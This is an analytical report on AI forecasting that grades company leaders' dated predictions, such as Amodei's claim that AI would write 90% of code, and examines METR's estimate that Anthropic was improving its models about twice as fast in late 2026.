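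Their own model had not predicted this. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. The team concluded that the model was wrong and tried several other ways to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date it gives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
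| Extend the speed-up that staff report from using AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the old model's simulations that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these results start from METR's estimate or from data supplied by Anthropic, so an error in either would shift several dates together. The last row is based on only a small, extreme fraction of the model's simulations. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates became later.

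A result to which a model gives a very low probability may also mean that the measurement is wrong. Suppose the chance of a true speed-up of 1.7 was 4% before METR's report, and that METR was five times as likely to publish such an estimate if the speed-up was real as if it was not. The probability then rises to 17%. To raise it above 50%, the estimate would have to be about 24 times as likely if the speed-up was real. The team had other reasons to doubt their model, so 4% is probably too low a starting point. But METR could publish little to help outsiders judge the strength of its evidence, because Anthropic had it redact most of what METR found most informative.

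### Objections to the November forecast

Karthik Tadepalli largely agreed with METR's findings when they came out but changed his mind within three weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic had probably given its researchers much more computing power for experiments. In one model he cites, doubling this from its usual level would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Dividing METR's 1.9 by 1.24 leaves about 1.5 for everything else. Some of the increase in computing power may itself be an effect of AI, since a company has good reason to buy more chips for researchers who have become more productive. But the chips cost money, and the company can't count on repeating the increase every year.

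Tadepalli also distrusts the very large speed-ups that Anthropic's staff reported. He calculates that if AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the newest models. Tadepalli infers that those models make researchers only about 1.3 times as fast. But the staff were choosing between the newest models and the older GPT-5.2, so his figure leaves out any speed-up that GPT-5.2 already provided.

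Other companies' data fit the slower view better. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. Naam estimated task lengths from OpenAI's and Google's records of real work, and found the original scenario's more than 100 times too high. Part of the gap comes from measuring different things, since *AI 2027* used METR's task lengths and its authors had warned that real work could be much harder.

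METR's report also doesn't cover what happens after AI takes over AI research. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives only a few months later. People who expect a longer wait often think that progress in fields such as medicine or business requires data that no one can gather inside a computer. Tadepalli says that faster research at Anthropic gives them no reason to change their minds. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks it gives them some. He asks whether each improvement in AI yields enough extra research to bring the next improvement sooner, even with a fixed supply of chips. He considers the report strong evidence for earlier automation of AI research and moderate evidence for an acceleration afterwards.

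Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the team moved in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. He also complains that people who followed the companies' own statements should have changed their forecasts months earlier.

The November forecast for 2027 can't be graded yet, and it may be hard to grade even after the year ends. It assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, but Lifland and colleagues urge companies to slow down, preferably through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If the companies agree to such a pause, the lack of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will not show that the forecast was wrong. If they pause only briefly, as OpenAI did in 2026, graders will have to decide whether the delay was substantial, and the team has not said how long a substantial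 delay is.

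## Company leaders' dated predictions

The heads of AI companies usually give only a date, in an interview or a blog post, while the AI Futures Project also publishes its models and probabilities. The table lists seven statements by Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sam Altman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI), and OpenAI as a company.

| Statement | Met if | At the deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
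| Amodei, October 2024: "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields | No deadline | Impossible to miss; Anthropic's firmer version, late 2026 or early 2027, is open |
| Musk, 2024: AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025 | One system out-thinks every person | No such system | Missed, and still not here |
| Altman, January 2025: AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | Agents noticeably change what companies produce | True of programming at some companies | Missed on the natural reading |
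| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | 90% of new code, at Anthropic or everywhere | About 50% at Anthropic, less at most other companies | Missed; 8 to 12 months late at Anthropic, not yet true everywhere |
| Altman, June 2025: systems that find new insights, likely in 2026 | AI makes a real discovery | Arrived before the deadline | Met, in mathematics |
| OpenAI, October 2025: an AI research intern by September 2026 | AI does well-defined research tasks under direction | OpenAI said it had one | Met by OpenAI's own account |
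| OpenAI, October 2025: an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | AI does research on its own | Not yet due | Open |

### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei's prediction about code is the easiest to check, because several companies have published figures. Asked about jobs, he said he thought the industry was three to six months from a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", according to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He expected programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, choose its overall design and judge whether it was secure, and that AI would make them more productive as long as such tasks remained. He thought AI would eventually take over those tasks too.

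"The code" could mean Anthropic's code or everyone's. "Writing" could cover all the code a model produces, including a script that someone runs once and deletes, or only merged code, which engineers have added to their company's shared code.

In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) checked the forecast in October 2025, a month after its outer deadline. He gave Amodei the benefit of the doubt and considered only Anthropic. From public statements and conversations with employees, he estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the company's merged lines, and about 90% on a minority of teams. If he counted every script that was at all useful, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, though hard to measure. The forecast was therefore wrong for merged code, which is what "code" usually means, but may have been right if every useful script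 counts.

That autumn, however, Amodei told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly", though journalists reported his first answer.

The forecast was much further off for software as a whole. That autumn, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade it. Claude gave it an F and estimated from industry surveys that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but Fortune (2026) gave a similar range in January, 20% to 40% at most businesses other than Anthropic.

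Anthropic did later reach 90%. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company considers this figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and because some of the remaining code wasn't typed by a person either. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that, in its filing for a stock market listing, the company put Claude's share of contributions to its code at more than 90% in September 2026. Anthropic therefore reached 90% 14 to 18 months after Amodei spoke, depending on how much the May figure left out.

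| Period | Anthropic | Google | Estimates for other companies or the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | | 25% | |
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | | |
| Autumn 2025 to January 2026 | About 50% (Greenblatt's estimate) | 50% | 20% to 40% |
| April and May 2026 | Over 80% | 75% | |
| September and October 2026 | Over 90% of "contributions" | | 47% |

The Google figures are for new code that engineers then review, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. The 47% comes from a survey of developers by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, reported in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026). In another survey, 1,149 people who write code or manage developers estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of code in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out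 that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

The company figures are all self-reported, and companies count different things. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* lists other companies' claims, which range from 20–30% at Microsoft to 84% at Chime, a financial company that had reported 29% four months earlier. Some companies count new code, some count shipped code, and some include anything a person wrote with AI's help. Anthropic doesn't specify in its filing whether a "contribution" is a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), and the company concedes that several of its internal metrics have no third-party verification.

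Managers have also started to push up the share of code written with AI. Jacobs reports in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* that Google ties the use of AI tools to some performance reviews. Meta wanted 65% of the engineers on some teams to write more than three-quarters of their code with AI in the first half of 2026. This pressure gives employees a reason to use AI even where it doesn't help.

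### What a share of code leaves out

AI can write a high share of a team's code without replacing that much human work. For example, AI would write 90% of the code if the team kept writing its usual 100 lines a day by hand and AI added 900 lines of tests and small scripts that nobody would have bothered with before.

According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the remaining 20% was still 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024 (8 × 0.2). In the third quarter the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much as in 2024, so even a remaining 10% would be more than 4.5 times the old output. Engineers who spend their days directing and reviewing Claude are surely not typing four times as much as before, so much of the remainder must be code that other programs generated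 or that Claude wrote but was not credited for.

The jump from 8 to 45 means that either output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, or the filing includes more kinds of code than the earlier essay did. The increase could be real, since Anthropic also reports that the value of its internal use of Claude grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

Neither figure measures productivity. METR (2026) notes that AI may write more lines than a person would for the same function, and that people may ask it for barely useful code. Anthropic agrees that its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain. Greenblatt guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive. For this reason, Jessica Taylor, who grades public AI predictions every year, rejected line count as a measure and marked Amodei's forecast "false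 in the relevant sense" in *2025 in AI predictions*.

That seems too strict, because Amodei spoke about who writes the code, and counting lines is a natural way to measure that. The blogger John Gruber set a calendar reminder to check the forecast after a year, expecting to laugh at it. A year later, he wrote in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but had mainly been too glib.

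### Powerful AI and a machine smarter than anyone

Amodei's best-known date is from his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" but might also take much longer, a prediction that no outcome could contradict. He made a testable forecast in a March 2025 talk. With 70% to 80% confidence, he expected that within two to four years, or between March 2027 and March 2029, AI would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do any remote job, including tasks that take months.

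Amodei's company, Anthropic, made a bolder forecast in a 2025 statement that Taylor quotes. It expected powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027", a range that ends roughly where Amodei's begins. Its definition also requires a system that can work alone for days or weeks and interface with the physical world. Neither forecast is due yet, but Anthropic's account from mid-2026 casts doubt on the earlier date. It reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

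Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of that size hardly matters in a forecast for the 2030s, but it is two to four times the length of a six-month forecast.

Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Taylor calls this mostly false but hard to grade because AI's abilities are uneven. A program can beat every mathematician at some problems and still fail at things most adults can do. In 2025, before that deadline, Musk said that superintelligence might come that year and would otherwise come "next year for sure", which means by 31 December 2026. He defined superintelligence as AI "smarter than any human at anything". METR's results from November, in which AI did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments, make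 this very unlikely. Taken literally, "for sure" is a probability of 100%, which gets the worst possible Brier score if he is wrong.

### Agents, insights and OpenAI's intern

In January 2025 Altman wrote that during the year the first AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own, may "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger, a website that tracks prominent predictions, counts this as a miss in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Altman said only that this "may" happen, so he was not strictly wrong, and he was partly right about programming. Anthropic's output of code per engineer had been flat for four years and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code rather than only suggesting it. But an ordinary reader would have taken Altman to mean companies in general, where agents had little visible effect.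 Benjamin Todd cites a figure that AI helped with only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. Agents became routine for programmers somewhat later, and 90% of the developers in the 2026 JetBrains survey used one every week.

Altman's forecast of June 2025 did better. He expected 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can "figure out novel insights". Taylor also quotes a later, more cautious forecast from OpenAI, which expected "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. By October 2026 AI had apparently solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, although mathematicians had not yet validated the most important proof. Altman's forecast therefore came true in at least one field, where OpenAI's later forecast was too cautious.

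OpenAI's two research targets are goals rather than forecasts, and Altman said when he announced them in October 2025 that the company might fail. In September 2026 OpenAI declared that it had built its intern, meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. OpenAI defined the test and judged the result itself. The claim looks generous because its agents failed two out of three one-day assignments in October, which would be a poor record for a human intern. The automated researcher, due in March 2028, would have to choose and carry out projects without human direction, so OpenAI will need a clearer test if outsiders are to accept the result.

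### Mostly wrong, or mostly late

Taylor's review covers many people besides company heads. She graded 12 predictions about 2025 and found one correct, one partly correct and ten false or probably false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. One person, for example, predicted that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Gary Marcus made the correct prediction, which was that no system would solve more than four tasks on a list of hard ones by the end of the year.

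She acknowledges that this count's main weakness is how she chose the predictions. She collected whatever came to her notice, and people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect AI to be impressive soon. People who expect little change in the next year seldom announce it. Her count is therefore a fair guide to bold public claims, but it doesn't show that people in general expect too much. She also counted a prediction as simply false although its author had given it only a 60% chance.

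Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and reached nearly the opposite verdict. He found that AI experts had underestimated progress, and that superforecasters (people with a proven record on political and economic questions) and the public had underestimated it even more. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months.

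The two reviews disagree partly because Taylor checks whether a prediction came true by its date, while Todd checks how far off it was. The forecast with a 60% chance was that an OpenAI model would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems in 2025. Taylor marks it false. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, which would be nine months after the forecast's deadline.

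Todd's rule just about fits Amodei's forecast if the forecast was about Anthropic, where the predicted six months became 14 to 18. It doesn't fit if the forecast was about all software, since AI's share was still about half after 18 months. Todd also worked out the rule after the fact, from only 18 months of data, so a prediction that takes three years to come true would still look like a failure.

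He doesn't claim that the rule holds for longer forecasts. OpenAI gave itself 29 months, until March 2028, to build an automated researcher. If the rule does hold, that becomes 87 months, and the date moves to January 2033.

### Sales talk or inside knowledge

People often ignore these forecasts because the forecasters are selling something. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $61 billion at the middle of the range. Each of the seven founders, including Amodei, planned to sell about $250 million of shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, though they have also made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their holdings. The same prospectus presents the 90% share of code as a sign of the company's productivity, but the figure also serves as advertising for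 Claude Code.

Forecasts of rapid progress matter even more to Anthropic's plans than the code figure does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. An investor who thinks AI that can build better AI is decades away has much less reason to buy the shares.

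None of this makes the forecasts false. But if they were mainly sales talk, leaders would usually err on the optimistic side and be slow to admit it. Amodei's record on code fits that pattern. His prediction was too early, and he later called it "absolutely true" when his company was at about 50%. Greenblatt found that claim more worrying than the original error. He advises putting little trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff statements and relying instead on precise figures in the company's formal publications.

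Defenders of the leaders reply that company leaders see models months before anyone else does. Anthropic's staff, for instance, were using Claude Mythos Preview before its release. Such early access should help most with predictions about the next few months and the leader's own company, but that is where Amodei missed. He was still much closer about Anthropic than about the rest of the industry, as one would expect, since he could see only Anthropic's work directly. OpenAI's modest forecast of "very small discoveries" is harder to explain as sales talk, because a company trying to impress investors would be unlikely to promise less than it delivered within a year.

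The other part of the defence is that leaders were wrong only about timing. This describes code at Anthropic well. It doesn't work for Musk, because a machine smarter than every person has not arrived, so nobody knows whether he was a few years early or simply wrong. The defence also needs a limit on the delay, because without one any failed forecast could be called late.

The best argument for still listening to leaders is Todd's comparison, which suggests that experts and superforecasters, who have less to sell, were further off over the same 18 months, at least on what AI can do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that most experts' forecasts fell far short of the imminent superintelligence leaders warned about. Todd has a stake too, having argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he also publishes his own forecasting errors. His comparison covers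 test scores and revenue much better than superintelligence, on which neither the leaders' nor the experts' forecasts can yet be judged.

Greenblatt wants company heads to make more forecasts for three to twelve months ahead, with clear rules for grading them. He wants them to predict which programming tasks AI can do alone and how much faster it makes their engineers, both of which matter more than whether a person or AI wrote the code.

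## The forecast that AI would speed up AI research

The shortest timelines depend on AI making AI research much faster. *AI 2027* estimates that the last stages of its scenario would take decades rather than months without this speedup.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which AI agents take over AI research and compress many years of progress into months. These models rest on a feedback loop. A company gives its AI a large share of the coding and experiments, so the next model arrives sooner, does more of the work and brings forward the one after it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that each round leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it helps build its successor. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

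### Why faster researchers may not double progress

Suppose a research project takes ten days. The researchers work for five of them and spend the other five waiting for experiments to run on the company's chips. If AI makes the researchers twice as fast, their work takes 2.5 days, but the wait is still five. The project takes 7.5 days, so progress is only 1.33 times as fast.

| Researchers' speed | Days working | Days waiting | Speed of progress |
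|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 times | 2.5 | 5 | 1.33 |
| 4 times | 1.25 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 12 times | 0.42 | 5 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5 | 2 |

If *w* is the share of time that researchers originally spent waiting and *u* is their uplift (how many times faster they work with AI), the speed of progress is

1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *u*)

Researchers can exceed this limit if AI also helps them choose better experiments. If they work twice as fast and skip two of the five days of experiments, the project takes 5.5 days and progress is 1.8 times as fast. But AI can also increase demand for chips. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that researchers at Anthropic used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more ideas with AI.

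Whether the loop feeds itself is a separate question. Suppose an improvement in AI makes research *m* times as fast. The next improvement of the same size takes *k* times as much research, because researchers have already used the easier ideas. If the first improvement took *t* months, the next one takes

*t* × *k* ÷ *m*

Each improvement arrives sooner than the last only if *m* is larger than *k*. Suppose the first takes 12 months and *m* is 1.5. If *k* is 1.2, the next three take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. If this pattern continued forever, the times would add up to 60 months, so AI would improve without limit in five years, and something would have to stop it before then. If *k* is 1.8, the next three take 14.4, 17.3 and 20.7 months, and progress keeps slowing.

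Waiting for chips makes *m* smaller. An improvement that doubles researchers' speed gives an *m* of 2 if they never have to wait. In the ten-day project it gives 1.33, and a second doubling gives only 1.2, because by then waiting takes up two-thirds of the time. If *k* is 1.5, the loop accelerates when *m* is 2 but fades when *m* is 1.33 or 1.2. Buying more chips can keep *m* up, but data centres take time to build.

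AI can make research much faster without starting a runaway loop in which each gain leads to a larger one. Most of the available evidence is about how much faster research has become, and much less is about whether such a loop exists.

### Trials with experienced programmers

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers brought 246 real tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. For those tasks, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

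The developers expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%, but they took 19% longer with AI than without it. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

These developers knew their code extremely well, which left little for AI to add, and the models were much weaker than those of late 2026. We can therefore infer little from the slowdown about programmers today. The gap between what the developers felt and what METR measured matters more, because much of the later evidence on AI research comes from asking staff how much faster AI makes them.

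METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and published new data the following February (METR 2026). Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, but neither result was precise enough to rule out no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks they most wanted to do with AI, which left the trial with the tasks where AI helped least. Developers had also begun to run several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

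This kind of trial times individual programming tasks, which correspond to the "days working" column in the table above, so it can't measure the speed of AI research.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's measures of automation

AI companies have tried to measure how much of their research AI does. Anthropic says people used to copy short snippets of code from chatbots into their own files, whereas agents now run code and hand hours of work to other agents. In September 2026 it published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning Claude carries out the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

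A straight line through those two figures reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% in early 2028. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates that Claude will be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. But many curves fit two points six months apart, and the last tasks to be automated will probably be the hardest.

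Even a precise figure for Claude's share would not show how fast research is going. If the index measured researchers' time, and Claude's 26% took them no time, they would be 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). They would be twice as fast at 50% and ten times as fast at 90%, so most of the gain comes at high shares. The calculation also assumes that Claude does work people would otherwise have done. If it leads many small projects that nobody would have bothered with, its share can rise without speeding up the important research.

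OpenAI reported in its November update that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46%. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, spends half an hour explaining it and checking the result, and does the task herself if the agent fails. In March this would have taken her 2.8 hours on average, hardly less than doing it alone. In October it would have taken 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%. The saving grew almost fivefold while the success rate only doubled, because in March the half-hour of supervision offset most of the time the agent saved.

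In practice she would also miss some of the agent's mistakes, and a failed attempt might still contain something useful. But the example shows how agents that fail more than half the time can be worth using. Its uplift of only 1.4 is closer to the small increase OpenAI found in its own rate of progress than to the huge gains some of Anthropic's staff report.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

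On 5 November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside study of the question so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation and algorithmic efficiency, records of its spending on running agents, and data on which employees had produced which advances.

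METR's access was limited. Anthropic refused a small number of requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's test scores. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a METR colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

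METR had not expected to find a large acceleration. It explained in its opening text (reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*) that research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power, so a clear speed-up would probably require some other input to grow remarkably. Ryan Greenblatt, who had checked Amodei's forecast about code, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

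Most of the team nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate.

### How METR measured the acceleration

The main public evidence is a rise in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI built the index with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who have sat different tests. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time. In a simple version, a model with ability *θ* taking a benchmark of difficulty *b* has an expected score of

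1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *a* sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models took both.

Anthropic's version adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, according to notes on Epoch AI by GitHub user hugobowne. Few results connect the private benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores and Epoch AI's are not directly comparable.

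On this index, Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They gained as much in a year as they had between October 2023 and October 2025, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

The interval makes the estimate look firmer than it is. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models and method. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the assumptions it tried fitted the data about equally well.

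High scores are one reason such an assumption can matter so much. Suppose *a* is 0.1. A model 20 points above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88%. Another ten points of ability raises its score to 95%, but ten more raises it only to 98%. As models approach full marks, a small error in the score therefore becomes a large error in the estimate of their ability. Models are increasingly close to full marks on Anthropic's benchmarks.

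METR's other adjustments move the figure in both directions. One of them, the inclusion of unreleased models, strengthens the case for a lasting change. The Indian Express lists three of these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. METR dated models by when most employees could use them, because a model can start helping with research long before its public release. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule out the possibility that Anthropic made one jump with Claude Mythos and then returned to its old pace, which the public models alone would leave open. The unreleased models also explain why METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's technical document on its Haiku 5.5 model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

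When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals', in which case the wider comparison could be a poor guide to Anthropic. METR also thought Anthropic's progress might have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make an ordinary year look fast.

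### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Tadepalli's suspicion that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments could still be right, because experiments and training are separate uses of chips.

Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could also have started the acceleration, and METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Rodriguez reports that such causes can't explain why the acceleration has lasted so long. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed, and one researcher there told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

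The 80% share matters less than the uncertainty about the total. Applied to METR's total of 1.9, it gives a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone, the figure the AI Futures Project used in its November forecasts. If the true total is closer to the 1.4 for all developers, the same share gives 1.3, the top of the range Greenblatt had expected.

Anthropic's employees gave much larger estimates in informal polls on the company's Slack, where they voted with emoji on how much more productive AI made them. On average, they said the best internal model in October made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and individual productivity gains are not the same as the company working faster.

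METR had criticised an Anthropic staff survey before, in a May review of the company's February risk report. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also doubted an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain. It guessed, with low confidence, that AI made employees about 1.55 times as fast overall and 1.75 times as fast at research engineering.

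Even so, a twelvefold gain in individual productivity is compatible with METR's estimate. In the ten-day project, researchers who work 12 times as fast make progress only 1.85 times as fast, because they still wait five days for experiments. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of their time its researchers actually spend waiting, so the match could be a coincidence. But the example shows that we can't tell from the polls whether progress has doubled, since raising the uplift from 4 to 12 increases the speed of progress only from 1.6 to 1.85 times.

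For now, AI mostly assists people. Researchers told METR that fully autonomous work contributes little to the most important parts of training a model, although they described "signs of life" there.

### Anthropic's threshold and the missing evidence

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for the point where AI speeds up research so much that two years of progress happen in one. Rodriguez says that before reaching this threshold, the company plans to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development.

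In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but estimated it at less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, its central estimate there was just under two, and it considered a figure above two plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR used one of the main indicators in that version to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast. Readers of the public version could not tell how close the company had come to its own limit.

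In September Anthropic still found no sustained doubling. The technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz. This conflicts less with METR's November estimate than it seems to, because 1.5 is the bottom of METR's confidence interval and METR used scores from newer models. A company that waits for firm proof of a doubling will also report one later than an evaluator that gives its best guess.

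On 2 November, three days before METR's report, Anthropic changed the risk warnings in its stock market filing. *Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company now expected, based on its forecasts for future models, that it might soon meet its policy's definition. The company also admitted that it had noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

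In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Based on the November report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had crossed its line for "dramatic acceleration". METR's central estimates are a total speed-up of 1.9, which is almost two, and a speed-up due to AI of about 1.7, so the answer depends on which figure is used. Both are too uncertain for the difference between them to settle the matter, and it would be odd for a safety measure to depend on that difference.

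Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which readers would most need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR was able to publish its conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence.

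Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious if the acceleration is dangerous, but it also means that the public is least able to check the claim when it matters most. McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks", but his reasons for withholding the details from METR's report would apply to that one too.

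Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, and evidence of fast progress could help the sale. But METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and it openly criticised Anthropic even though it thought it might lose future access by doing so. These are good reasons to take METR's judgement seriously, but they can't replace the evidence.

### Whether the loop is strong enough

Ramez Naam argues that the loop is too weak to produce an explosion. His estimates from real research tasks, which were far below those from benchmarks, bear on *m*, the gain in research speed from each improvement in AI. If a model's benchmark scores rise quickly but it is dependable only on tasks that take minutes, a large improvement in AI may add little to research speed, leaving *m* close to 1.

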